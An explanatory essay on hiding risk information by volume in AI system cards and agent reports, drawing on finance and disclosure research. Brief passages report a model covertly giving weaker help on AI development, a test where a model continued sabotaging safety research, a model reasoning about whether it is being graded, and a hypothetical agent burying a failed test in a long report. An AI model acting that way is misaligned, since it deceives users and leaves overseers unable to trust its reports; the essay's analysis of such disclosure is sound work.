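# Obfuscation by Volume in AI System Cards, Disclosures and Model Explanations

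## What does it mean to hide risk information by volume?

Obfuscation by volume means making important information hard to find by surrounding it with a lot of low-value text, rather than omitting or misstating it. Finance researchers have long looked for it in company annual reports. People now also suspect it of AI companies, which publish safety documents of several hundred pages with their new models, and of the models themselves, which write long explanations of their answers and accounts of their work.

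One score from June 2026 illustrates the problem. That month, the AI company Anthropic released a new model in two forms: Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards and is open to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is 319 pages long. A table on page 79 reports results from simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which an AI model plays the user over many turns and Anthropic grades whether the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The older Claude Mythos Preview did so in 70% of conversations, and Mythos 5 in 54%.

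In the two-page summary at the front, Anthropic mentions "some regressions" in this area but gives no figure. It adds that changes to its chat service claude.ai's system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before every conversation) largely dealt with them. Fable 5 scored 96% with that prompt. Developers who build apps directly on the model do not get the prompt, and without it Fable 5 scored 58%, compared with 74% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

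The drop may be partly noise. The margins on the two Mythos scores are 13 and 14 points, and if these are ordinary 95% intervals, the 16-point difference has a margin of about 19 points. But Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and judged the new model slightly weaker overall. It more often suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm, advice that clinicians dispute.

### The documents and their readers

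A system card is the document an AI company publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, safety tests and remaining risks. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, uses the term only for documents about several models working together and calls a document about a single model a "model card", but people now use the two names for the same thing. Organizations that sent comments to the agency disagreed about who should read these documents. The Association for Computing Machinery had experts and trained members of the community in mind, Mozilla thought of regulators starting an investigation, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted something the average person could understand.

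Companies publish risk reports periodically to assess the risk from all their models together. The most likely readers are regulators and outside safety researchers. Anthropic uses its risk reports to explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together, and its system cards to explain how one new model changes that picture, so readers need both to follow the whole argument. The card for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to the public version of the August 2026 risk report, which has redactions.

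Both kinds of document usually open with an executive summary of a page or two, written for journalists, customers and busy officials who may read nothing else.

AI models write the other two kinds of text. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is what a model writes while working towards an answer. Safety researchers and automated monitors read it for signs of trouble, while users often see only a summary. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, and its work report describes what it has done. The report is for whoever set the task, who may well read it instead of checking the work.

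### Three conditions

Obfuscation by volume requires that a document contain material information and that the surrounding text make the intended reader less likely to find it.

Whether a document includes a risk is the easiest thing to check, and most checks go no further. Before publishing the June card, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asked it whether the alignment chapter contained material misrepresentations, left out important concerns or otherwise fell short. The model replied that every substantive concern it had found in the internal record appeared in the draft with quantitative results. This is useful evidence that the chapter didn't omit concerns, but hardly any evidence about whether it buried them, because a finding on the chapter's least-read page would still count as included.

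Information is material if it would probably change a reasonable reader's decision, but reasonable readers differ. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, discusses the self-harm results. The reviewer was tentatively pleased that scores were lower outside claude.ai, because the policy behind the grading seemed too cautious, but allowed that the answers might really be unsafe. A developer of an app for teenagers would probably view the lower scores differently.

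The condition about surrounding text requires comparing the published document with a version that leaves out its low-value text. Every reader has an attention budget, the limited time and effort they will spend on a document. Let *p* be the chance that the intended reader, on that budget, finds the item in the published document, and *q* the chance that they find it in the shorter version. Volume hides the item to the extent that *p* is lower than *q*. The comparison leaves out only low-value text because any added sentence lowers *p* a little, and without this restriction every long document would count as hiding the item. Which text is low-value depends on the reader, since a page of test settings that is of little use to a customer may be what a researcher at another laboratory needs.

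The score on page 79 is a mild case by this standard. It is material at least to developers who serve people in distress, who could find it fairly quickly because the contents list has an entry for suicide and self-harm. A reader with no reason to look for it would learn from the summary that something had got worse, but not by how much.

Another passage in the same card drew a stronger complaint. In it, Anthropic disclosed that in a narrow set of cases Fable 5 would, without telling the user, give weaker help with building advanced AI models. The LessWrong reviewer described the disclosure as "buried inside the model card". People still noticed it, many were furious, and Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. When a document has many expert readers who talk to one another, only one of them has to find the passage. A buried passage is more likely to be missed in an agent's work report,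 which may have only one reader, in a hurry.

### What it is not

Other practices can leave a reader just as badly informed, and critics often run them together with volume.

| Practice | What stands in the reader's way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The fact is not in the document | OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware or training method in its technical report, as NTIA notes |
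| Vague wording | The statement is too general to use | Meta described the training data of LLaMA 2 as a "new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
| Jargon | The reader finds the passage and cannot follow it | Mythos 5 writes some of its reasoning in dense, clipped, jargon-filled phrases, Anthropic reports |
| Misleading framing | Nearby reassurance makes the fact seem smaller | A summary opens with news that a model performs much like its predecessors, and only then reaches the regressions |
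| Redaction | The reader can see a gap but not what belongs in it | Anthropic publishes its August 2026 risk report with passages removed |
| Obfuscation by volume | The fact is present and clear, and hard to find | A fall in a safety score appears once, in a table deep inside a card of several hundred pages |

To distinguish volume from other kinds of obfuscation, we can imagine deleting the other pages and see whether the problem goes away. Suppose an editor cut the June card down to its summary and the self-harm table. The table would then be hard to miss, but the relevant paragraph of the summary would still open with the claim that the new models "perform similarly to our previous models" and mention the regressions two sentences later.

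*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares the card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It criticizes Anthropic for reporting safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and describes comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. This criticism is mainly about framing, and a shorter card could draw the same criticism just as easily.

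### Effect and intent

The worry that someone might do this on purpose comes from finance, and its best-known statement is by John Dingell, a US congressman from Michigan. After the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, *Fortune* quoted him on the company's annual report: "One way to hide a log is to put it in the woods." Dingell meant complexity as much as length. He argued that Enron's managers did not have to lie because the complexity of the reports was enough, though he added that they probably lied too.

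*Management Risk Incentives and the Readability of Corporate Disclosures* (Chakrabarty, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2018) begins with Dingell's remark and gives a motive for hiding information by volume. Managers who leave material facts out of an annual report expose the company to expensive lawsuits. Putting those facts in voluminous prose gives them some protection, because they did disclose them, though securities law partly addresses this with the idea of buried facts. A duty to disclose can therefore give someone with bad news a reason to write more.

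A motive to hide information doesn't prove that anyone did so, and the same page can be produced innocently. The most useful vocabulary for this comes from three scholars of organisational communication, Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, whose paper *Managing Opacity* (2016) separates visibility from transparency. Information is visible when a record of it exists, its owner has approved its release, and outsiders can get at it. Their access depends on whether they know the information exists, how its owner has classified it, what skill it demands and how much effort it takes. One of the paper's examples is a library catalogue at the London School of Economics in the early 1970s that listed books in the order they had arrived. Nobody had hidden the books, but finding one took a long time.

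Stohl and colleagues propose that, contrary to the usual assumption, more visibility reduces transparency past some point, and they describe two ways this happens. In inadvertent opacity, an organisation releases so much that important items are unintentionally lost among the rest. In strategic opacity, an organisation that must appear open releases a mass of material so that readers spend their effort on unimportant items and miss the one it wants to conceal. The paper argues from illustrations and does not measure the effect, so the claim remains a hypothesis. The argument is also weaker if accessibility, which they treat as a component of visibility, includes the effort needed to find something. A fact that takes hours to find was then never very accessible, and the problem looks more like low accessibility than too much visibility. The distinction between the two kinds of opacity holds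 either way.

The three conditions above describe an effect on the reader, so inadvertent opacity meets them as fully as strategic opacity does. Intent matters a great deal when assigning blame, but the document alone seldom shows it. Internal drafts or emails might, as might a long series of documents that always place bad results deeper than good ones. NTIA described a similar problem with AI documentation in general. Because companies follow no common format, an outsider cannot tell whether an odd emphasis reflects a decision by executives or a feature of the system.

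### Length without an aim to conceal

One good reason for a long card is that the company ran many tests. Workroom Productions (2026), a software-testing site, contrasts six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 with more than 200 pages in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The later card covers far more, including honesty, evasion and a psychologist's analysis of the model. Skipping those tests would have made the card shorter but left the public less informed.

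Descriptions of methods also add length, and outside experts want more of them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain that public safety information rarely includes a test's exact conditions, or enough detail to judge whether its conclusions generalise and whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Some of the text that makes a number hard to find is also needed to interpret it. A reader who saw only the self-harm score of 54% would not know that it applies to the model without a system prompt, or that its margin is 14 points.

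Short summaries can also omit important conditions. Simula summarises one result in the June card, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, as showing that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The summary leaves out that the rates, 14% for Mythos 5 and 2% for Mythos Preview, came from a test in which the institute started the model partway through a record of sabotage and watched whether it carried on. When the institute did not prompt it in this way, Mythos 5 sabotaged nothing. The sevenfold difference therefore describes how often the models continued sabotage that was already under way.

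A single card also has to serve customers, regulators and rival researchers, and what one of them needs is padding to another. University of California, Berkeley researchers told NTIA that long model and system cards are "incredibly important" but do not serve the needs of users or affected people. Even specialists read selectively. The LessWrong reviewer admitted to skipping parts of the June card, and the same reviewer's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on the successor card, concentrated on what had changed.

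An AI model can hide risk information by volume without intending to conceal anything, if training rewards a style of writing that has that effect. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes reasons, almost never in words, about whether something is grading its work, and that this reasoning leads it to put more emphasis on how it is complying with its instructions. After a long coding job in which one test failed, an agent with that habit might truthfully report the failure in one sentence among several paragraphs about the instructions it followed. The person who set the task could then skim the report, miss the failure and ship the code.

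## Why do readers miss what a long document plainly says?

The unravelling argument in economics implies that people who cannot lie also cannot hide bad news from a sensible audience. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

Suppose ten companies sell products rated 1 to 10 for quality, with one company at each level. Each company knows its own rating and can prove it to buyers at no cost, and buyers know this. If all ten stay silent, buyers will assume the average, 5.5, so companies 6 to 10 do better by disclosing. The average of the silent companies is then 3, so companies 4 and 5 disclose too. That lowers the average to 2, so company 3 discloses, and then to 1.5, so company 2 does. Only company 1 has no reason to disclose, so buyers assume that any silent company has the lowest quality.

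The unravelling argument depends on strict assumptions. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides hosted by Duke University, lists two: that the market knows the manager always has the information, and that disclosing it costs nothing. Buyers also have to be extremely suspicious of silence. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) notes that people in earlier experiments were not suspicious enough, so unravelling failed.

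Long documents also violate the assumption that reading takes no effort. In the example, buyers learn a company's quality as soon as the company discloses it, which is reasonable when the disclosure is a single number. But a customer with a 319-page system card may go for months without learning something the company disclosed on the first day. Being suspicious of silence doesn't help this customer much, because someone who has seen no bad news may be reading a document that contains none or may have skipped the page it was on.

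Readers could perhaps treat length itself as a warning. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) sets out the argument. Companies must tell the truth, but each chooses whether its report is simple or hard to follow. Suppose companies of quality 1, 2 and 3 all choose hard reports. A reader who knows this will never guess above 3 and will sometimes guess lower, so company 3 would rather report simply. Company 2 then has the same reason to switch. Only the worst company still writes a hard report, and readers who see one assume the worst. If readers behaved like this, obfuscation by volume would be pointless, because a long report would hurt a company as much as the bad news in it.

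Actual readers may be less suspicious than that, and Jin and colleagues went on to test whether they are. Suspicion would also often be unfair, since companies have honest reasons to write long documents. Even deliberate complexity is not always a bad sign. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (2023), a theoretical paper on product design, considers buyers who get only a rough impression of a product when they inspect it. In that setting, the designer of a good product may make it more complex so that buyers rely less on that impression. The designer of a bad one may simplify it and gamble that buyers get a good impression.

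### The cost of reading

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so people have to choose carefully what they spend their attention on (quoted in Jonaityte and Warglien, *Attention and Organizations*; essay discussed in Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). On this view, readers who skip most of a long document may be making a sensible choice about how to use their time.

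*The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting* (Bloomfield, 2002) applies similar reasoning to markets. It proposes that the harder a statistic is to extract from public data, the less completely prices reflect it, whereas the efficient markets hypothesis usually holds that prices fully reflect all public information. The hypothesis comes from models in which all investors are rational, so slow price reactions don't necessarily imply irrational investors.

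A rational reader can miss something important when a document is too long to be worth reading. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's report contains a fact worth $2,000 to her. Reading the report is then worth $100. If it takes an hour to read and she values her time at $60 an hour, she reads it. If the company makes the report five times as long, reading it would take $300 worth of her time, so she skips it. Even if her 5% estimate is right, she will miss such a fact one time in twenty.

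The same reasoning explains why anyone reads at all. If prices already reflected everything in a report, the people who dug through it would earn nothing and would stop. Some information has to stay out of the price long enough for those who can extract it easily, such as a fund with good software or a specialist in the industry, to profit from it. Readers of an AI company's system card have less to gain, because someone who finds a fallen safety score on page 79 usually can't trade on it. By Bloomfield's logic, fewer people should therefore dig, other things being equal. Professional duty and curiosity evidently make up for some of the missing profit, since volunteers on public forums read these cards closely.

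Companies can change how much effort a disclosure takes to read without changing the facts in it. In *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2002) modelled how the presentation of information affects market prices when investors have limited attention and processing power. For instance, they examined the effect of reporting figures in more or less aggregated form.

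### A reader with time for twenty items

Simple probability gives a sense of how much harm filler can do. Suppose a document contains 100 items of equal length, five of them material, and the reader's attention budget covers 20 items picked at random. The chance of missing all five is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32.

The first material item has 80 chances in 100 of being among the items the reader skips. If it is, the next has 79 in 99, and so on. Now the company adds 100 items of filler and changes nothing else. The reader still manages only 20, and the chance of missing everything important becomes

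(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) ≈ 0.59.

The reader would have to read 40 items to get back to 32%. The chance of finding any given one of the five falls from 20% to 10%, so *q* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.1 in the notation used earlier.

These figures apply to a reader who needs only one of the five items to realise that something is wrong. A reader who needs all five has about a 1 in 4,900 chance of finding them, even in the shorter document.

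Most people tend to start at the front rather than pick pages at random, so the position of the filler matters more than the amount. If someone reads the first 20 items and stops, a hundred filler items at the back do no harm, but 20 at the front take up everything that person reads.

A good summary removes much of the problem. If it lists three of the five material items, anyone who reads it learns those three, however long the rest of the document is. Filler then affects only whether readers find the other two. A reader who goes on to sample 20 of the remaining items misses both of them 63% of the time in the short document and 81% of the time in the long one. A summary that lists none of the five could be worse than no summary if it leads the reader to stop there.

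A search function helps readers who know what to look for, but not those who haven't thought of the risk. An investor who searches an annual report for "recall" and gets eight results can read all eight, however long the report is. If filler repeats the word until there are 60 results, an investor with time to read 20 has only a one in three chance of opening the right one.

Other readers can make a bigger difference. Suppose ten people each read 20 random items of the longer document and tell one another about anything important. Each has a 0.59 chance of missing all five material items, so the chance that all ten miss them is 0.59 to the tenth power, or about 0.5%. If one specialist reads the whole document and tells the others, that chance falls to zero. This is roughly how people learned about the passage in the Fable 5 card on weaker help with AI development.

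The calculation assumes that the ten people read different pages. Ten journalists who all read the same two-page summary are no better than one. It also assumes that the specialist has a reason to do the reading. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which players want their choices to match other players' choices, much as a short-term trader cares about what other traders will believe. They proved that players who could understand a disclosure will sometimes choose not to analyse it, because they want to match players who can't. In laboratory experiments, this pressure made capable players less likely to analyse the disclosure, especially when they thought the others would not understand it.

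### An experiment with truthful but difficult reports

Jin and colleagues ran their experiment in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. The main sessions had 294 participants, none older than 25, who played 30 rounds of a game with randomly assigned partners. In each round a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10 and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could not misreport the number, but chose the report's length, from 1 to 20. At length 1 the other player, the receiver, saw the number itself. At length 20 the receiver saw a table of 20 whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to it.

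The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. After every round, both players learned the true number, the length of the report and the guess. Roles also changed at random, so everyone practiced both.

Senders used short reports, of five numbers or fewer, less than half the time. If unravelling worked, they would have kept their reports simple for every secret number except perhaps 1. Most chose the maximum length of 20 when the secret number was 1 or 2, and a length of 1 when it was 9 or 10. For secret numbers in the middle of the range, they chose lengths of 15 or more about a third of the time, even in the second half of the session.

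Receivers' median guess was right for every secret number, but their mistakes did not cancel out. On average, they guessed 1.2 too high when the number was 1, 0.9 too high when it was 2, and about 0.4 too low when it was 9 or 10. With reports of length 20, the average guess was 0.66 too high.

Some of this error would occur even without bias. A receiver cannot guess below 1, so any wrong guess about a secret number of 1 is too high. To separate such error from bias, Jin and colleagues modelled a receiver who makes as many adding mistakes as real people do, knows it, and correctly understands that long reports tend to come with low numbers. They also had this receiver guess blindly about 7% of the time, to allow for confusion. For long reports of low numbers, the model receiver guessed 0.71 too high, and real receivers 0.77 too high. So nearly all of the error that benefited senders with bad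 news could come from the difficulty of the task, much as Bloomfield's rational investors miss information that is hard to extract.

The model's predictions were wrong for numbers in the middle of the range. A sensible receiver who quickly adds up a long report and gets 5 should suspect a mistake and guess lower, because long reports usually hide low numbers. The model therefore predicted that receivers would guess 0.18 too low on these numbers, but real receivers guessed 0.10 too high.

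Jin and colleagues' main explanation is overconfidence. After the game, 160 participants took a test that involved adding up four sets of 20 numbers. About 34% got all four right, but 42% believed they had. When the researchers built this degree of overconfidence into their model, it predicted that receivers would guess 0.02 too high on middle numbers, and it fitted the actual guesses much better overall. They also tested naivety as an explanation, classing 12.6% of participants as naive because they thought the numbers behind the longest reports were higher than they were. Adding naivety on that scale improved the model only slightly.

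Most participants understood the senders' strategy, at least when asked about it directly. They estimated that the average secret number behind reports of length 16 to 20 was 2.5, when it was 3.6. While playing, they had guessed 4.2 for the same reports. They seem to have known in general that a long report meant bad news, but still trusted their own addition during play.

The evidence that readers make these mistakes is firmer than the evidence on why they make them. In the October 2018 version of the paper, Jin and colleagues attributed the success of complex reports to overconfidence. In the 2022 journal version, they wrote only that naivety or overconfidence could be driving the mistakes. They also gave 70 participants an extra adding test and told them how common each answer was. The participants' answers were still too high, by an average of 0.95 when the correct answer was 1 and 0.82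 when it was 2. The corresponding errors in the game were 1.33 and 1.27, but the groups were too small to tell whether the difference was real.

Thirty rounds of feedback did not solve the problem. At the start, receivers' payoffs on medium and long reports were about 18% below the best they could have achieved, and by the end they were still about 13% below. Meanwhile, senders with low numbers learned to make their reports longer. In an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, senders could stay silent instead, and repeated feedback pushed players towards full disclosure. People may learn to distrust silence more easily than length.

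Unlike a long document, the table in the game has no filler, because every number counts towards the total. A receiver who finds one number has learned almost nothing, whereas the important sentence in a system card may be clear by itself but hard to find. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effort of processing information than about search. The participants were also young people with a minute to think and no tools, and a calculator would have made the longest report easy. Jin and colleagues suggest selling access to a calculator in a future experiment, and expect that overconfident people would not pay enough for it.

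Jin and colleagues also describe an experiment by de Clippel and Rozen in which the receiver had to count red and blue balls in a display. Most senders again made the task harder when doing so benefited them. This task is closer to reading a cluttered page, though it too requires the receiver to take in the whole display.

### How much people read

Outside the laboratory, many people never open the document. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for retail software opened the licence agreement, and most of those who opened it read only a small part.

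"Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?" tested a popular idea in law and economics, that a minority of careful readers protects everyone else. If enough shoppers refuse bad terms, sellers have to offer decent ones to all. But if only 0.2% of shoppers read the terms, they are too few to put much pressure on a seller. These readers resemble the specialist in the twenty-item example, except that a shopper who reads a licence and walks away doesn't tell anyone why.

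Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The sign-up page let them skip the privacy policy, and 74% did. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should take about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which should take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed these clauses.

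The experiment shows how little a written disclosure protects an ordinary person who wants to get on with something else, although the stakes were low and some people may have assumed that a website would never ask for anything outrageous, or that no court would enforce it. It is weaker evidence about volume, because if hardly anyone opens a document, a version half as long might also go unread. In that case, *p* and *q* are both close to zero and the filler has hidden nothing. Length could still be one reason people don't start reading, since participants who felt more overloaded by information were less likely to read terms of service.

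Even investors, who have money at stake, seem to make little use of company annual reports when they are first filed. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) counted requests for these reports from 2003 to 2012 on EDGAR, the public database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The average publicly traded company's report drew 28.4 requests in total on the filing day and the day after. *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2018) quotes figures from the paper showing that half of companies had nine requests or fewer on the filing day. Companies without publicly traded shares had only slightly fewer requests, which suggests that people deciding whether to buy shares were not the main source of demand.

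Counting requests can overstate or understate how many people read a report, because some people download it and never look at it, while others get the same information from a Bloomberg terminal or a similar service that the EDGAR logs don't cover. The average also doesn't show who the readers are. *Attentive Options Traders* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research on EDGAR users which found that a small group, probably sophisticated investors, looked up a great deal of information, particularly around major announcements. It also cites findings that professional analysts consulted EDGAR before making earnings forecasts, and that their forecasts were more accurate when they did. So annual reports seem to have a few serious expert readers and not many others.

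### Share prices that react late

If so few people read annual reports when they come out, share prices may be slow to reflect what is new in them. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) tested this on the annual and quarterly reports that US public companies filed from 1995 to 2014. It compared each report with the one from a year earlier and scored how similar the wording was. One of its four scores divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five words out of six, so they score 0.83.

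New wording was usually bad news, with 86% of changes making the tone more negative. Cohen and colleagues calculated that buying shares in the companies that had changed their wording least, and betting against those that had changed it most, would have returned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month over the following year, after adjustment for standard risk factors. One version of the calculation using only the reports' "Risk Factors" section gave 1.88% a month, although they treat their results for individual sections as suggestive. Prices barely moved when the reports came out, but did move over the following months as the news emerged in other ways.

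Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with Baxter International, a medical products company. In earlier reports, Baxter had warned of possible additional charges related to the Colleague, its pump for delivering drugs and fluids. In its annual report, filed in February 2010, it warned that the charges could be "substantial" and mentioned the Colleague almost three times as often as the year before. The share price didn't react. The *New York Times* reported in late April that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The share price fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around these articles.

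Anyone could have found the new wording in minutes by comparing the two reports in a word processor, yet the market took two months to react. Baxter is one case, which the researchers picked for its clarity, but the average results follow the same pattern.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that investors miss the changes because reports have become longer and more complex. The average annual report in their sample has about 44,000 words, which would take about three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Their explanation is plausible, but they do not test whether prices react more slowly to longer reports. They do show that changed wording predicts returns even after they control for a report's length and its increase in length. The study is good evidence that investors overlook plain statements in long documents, but weaker evidence that a shorter document would have helped.

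There is more direct evidence that attention matters. Using the EDGAR logs, Cohen and colleagues identified reports that many users had downloaded along with the previous year's version, presumably to compare them. Prices did react to these reports when they were filed, and the later returns were more muted. A typical increase in the share of users who downloaded both versions cut the predictive power of changed wording by 22% on one of the four similarity scores, and the effect was statistically significant for two.

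About a third of the reports explicitly compared the present with the past, in phrases such as "compared to last year". The late price reaction came mainly from the other two thirds. Companies that include such phrases may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the phrases made the difference, but it is consistent with the idea that a few well-placed words can save readers a great deal of searching.

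Patterns in share prices often weaken once researchers publish them and traders exploit them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nguyen and Shim (2026) checked whether this one had, using the 1,000 largest US stocks from April 1995 to September 2025. (Que Nguyen is not the Nguyen who co-wrote *Lazy Prices*.) Each quarter they divided the stocks into three groups by how much the wording of the latest report had changed. The group with the most changes did 1.5% a year worse than all the stocks together, and the group with the fewest did 1.4% better. From 2015 onwards, after the period that Cohen and colleagues studied, the gap was larger, with the first group doing 2.4% a year worse and the second 1.7% better.

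One of their examples is Citigroup, whose annual report filed in February 2008 included new cautions about how it valued its trading portfolios. Its similarity score fell from 0.72 to 0.50, while the scores of other large banks rose slightly. By March 2009 Citigroup's shares had fallen below $1. The method, which can only detect problems that management has put into words, gave little warning about Enron or Silicon Valley Bank.

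Nguyen and Shim work for Research Affiliates, an investment firm with a commercial interest in such signals, and they admit that the last decade may have favoured large, stable companies for other reasons. They attribute the effect partly to limited attention and partly to companies' habit of slipping bad news into revised filings. They also suggest that investors want to be paid for the uncertainty that a rewritten report reveals. That seems inconsistent with the result, because investors who demand extra return for holding a risky stock should on average get it, and the companies that rewrote their reports did worse. The gap may shrink as more investors use AI models to compare filings from year to year, a practice that Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes.

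Some investors reacted quickly. Traders who expect bad news buy more options that pay out if a share price falls well below its present level, so those options become expensive compared with others on the same share. Cheng and colleagues found that this happened after companies filed heavily rewritten annual reports, mostly in the weeks just after filing. The reaction was much stronger when the new wording was more negative, and it was concentrated in companies that few analysts followed, where careful reading would give a trader the biggest advantage.

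Inattention alone does not seem to explain the late reaction in share prices. Cheng and colleagues found it mainly in companies whose shares have traded options, and found no significant sign of it in the others. If the only cause were that nobody read the reports, it should have appeared in both groups. The researchers think informed investors prefer to trade options where they can, and that obstacles to trading between the options and stock markets slow the share price's response to the news. Where there are no options, these investors trade the shares directly, and the price adjusts sooner.

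Cohen and colleagues had argued that obstacles to trading were not a significant cause of the delay. The companies with the most rewriting were slightly larger than the others and cheaper to bet against, so it should have been easy to profit from their bad news. The two papers disagree about why prices reacted late, but the options evidence suggests that expert readers found the changes within weeks. Unlike the specialist in the twenty-item example, these readers had no reason to tell anyone, because their profit depended on other investors not knowing yet.

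## What do readability and length measures capture?

Researchers who compare thousands of annual reports cannot watch people read them, so they use measures that a computer can calculate from the text. The best-known measures estimate how difficult the sentences are. Others count a document's length or estimate how much of it is filler, which is closer to measuring obfuscation by volume.

### The Fog index

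The Fog index, which Robert Gunning published in 1952, dominates this research. Efretuei and Hussainey (2023), in *The Fog index in accounting research*, reviewed 126 articles from leading accounting journals between 2008 and 2020. The index depends on the length of sentences and on the share of "complex" words, meaning those with three or more syllables:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

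The result is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs to follow the text. Take an invented passage from a safety document:

> During evaluation, the assistant erased customer records without permission in nine of sixty trials. Developers should require confirmation before deletion.

These two sentences have 20 words, an average of 10 each. Seven of the words, or 35%, are complex: "evaluation", "assistant", "customer", "permission", "developers", "confirmation" and "deletion". The Fog index is therefore 0.4 × (10 + 35) = 18, which suggests a reader two years into a postgraduate degree. Now suppose the company rewrites it:

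> We ran many tests on the new tool. It sorts mail, fills in forms and keeps notes. Staff who tried it found it quick and easy to use. It did well on most tasks. In nine of sixty trials it wiped client files when no one had told it to. It wrote clear notes at the end of each job. You should have it check with you before it wipes a file. We plan to run more tests quite soon.

The new version has 80 words in eight sentences, so the average is still 10, but it has no complex words. Its Fog index is 0.4 × (10 + 0) = 4, suitable for a nine-year-old. The company still reports the failure and the number of trials, in plainer words. But the failure has moved from the first sentence to the fifth, so someone who reads only the first half will learn only that the tool is quick and did well on most tasks.

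The index is an average, so it doesn't depend on the order of the sentences or the length of the document. It would still be 4 if the company shuffled the sentences or printed the same filler ten times. A company could hide a result in a large volume of text and still improve its score.

The index also has problems with difficult text, which Gunning designed it to detect. Loughran and McDonald argued in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014) that it suits annual reports badly, because it counts "company", "management", "operations" and "agreement" as complex words, though investors understand them easily. Sentence length would be a better guide, but it is hard to measure in a document full of lists, headings and abbreviations.

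Readability formulas that count syllables can misjudge how hard the words in a system card are. They count "evaluation", "capability" and "deployment" as complex, although almost anyone who opens a card will know these words. They count "logit", a number that a model calculates before it picks its next word, as easy.

Tables can distort the score even more. Software usually looks for a full stop to find the end of a sentence, and a table may not contain one. Suppose a page has nine sentences of 20 words each and a table of 200 words. A program that treats the table as a single sentence will calculate an average of (180 + 200) / 10 = 38 words instead of 20, which adds 7.2 to the Fog index. Chat transcripts lower the score because people and chatbots often write short sentences to each other, so a company could make its card look more readable by adding 50 pages of them.

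### Other readability formulas

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level replaces the count of complex words with the average number of syllables per word:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs to understand a text. The original passage has 46 syllables in 20 words, for a grade of about 15, and the rewritten one has 86 in 80, for a grade of about 1. Like the Fog index, the formula doesn't count the rewritten passage's extra length against it. Researchers often choose the formula because it is widely used. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), a study of the scores ChatGPT gives to research abstracts, makes it the main readability measure for that reason.

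The Bog index, from a commercial program called StyleWriter, addresses one of Loughran and McDonald's complaints by grading words on familiarity rather than syllable count, so "company" counts as easy. It also penalises passive verbs and other habits that make prose heavy. Efretuei and Hussainey found only three accounting studies that used it. In a system card, it would probably miss familiar words with a special meaning, such as "red teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

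In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) tested how well these formulas match readers' judgments. They compared 15 traditional measures with six based on language models, using five sets of English texts whose difficulty was already known, mostly from human ratings. They scored each measure with a correlation that is 1 when the measure ranks the texts as people do and 0 when there is no relation. The Fog index scored between 0.15 and 0.57, depending on the texts. The best traditional measure was a count of difficult words. A language model asked to rate each text scored between 0.43 and 0.73.

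Belem and colleagues also looked at the reasons people gave for 90 of their ratings. People mentioned wording most, but they often mentioned the subject itself, for instance that a concept belonged in a university chemistry class. A language model can take the subject into account, which a formula based on syllables can't, so it would be the better choice for judging whether a customer could follow a given page of a system card. But the texts in the study averaged between 66 and 199 words, depending on the set, so the results don't cover the difficulty of finding the relevant paragraph in a 319-page card.

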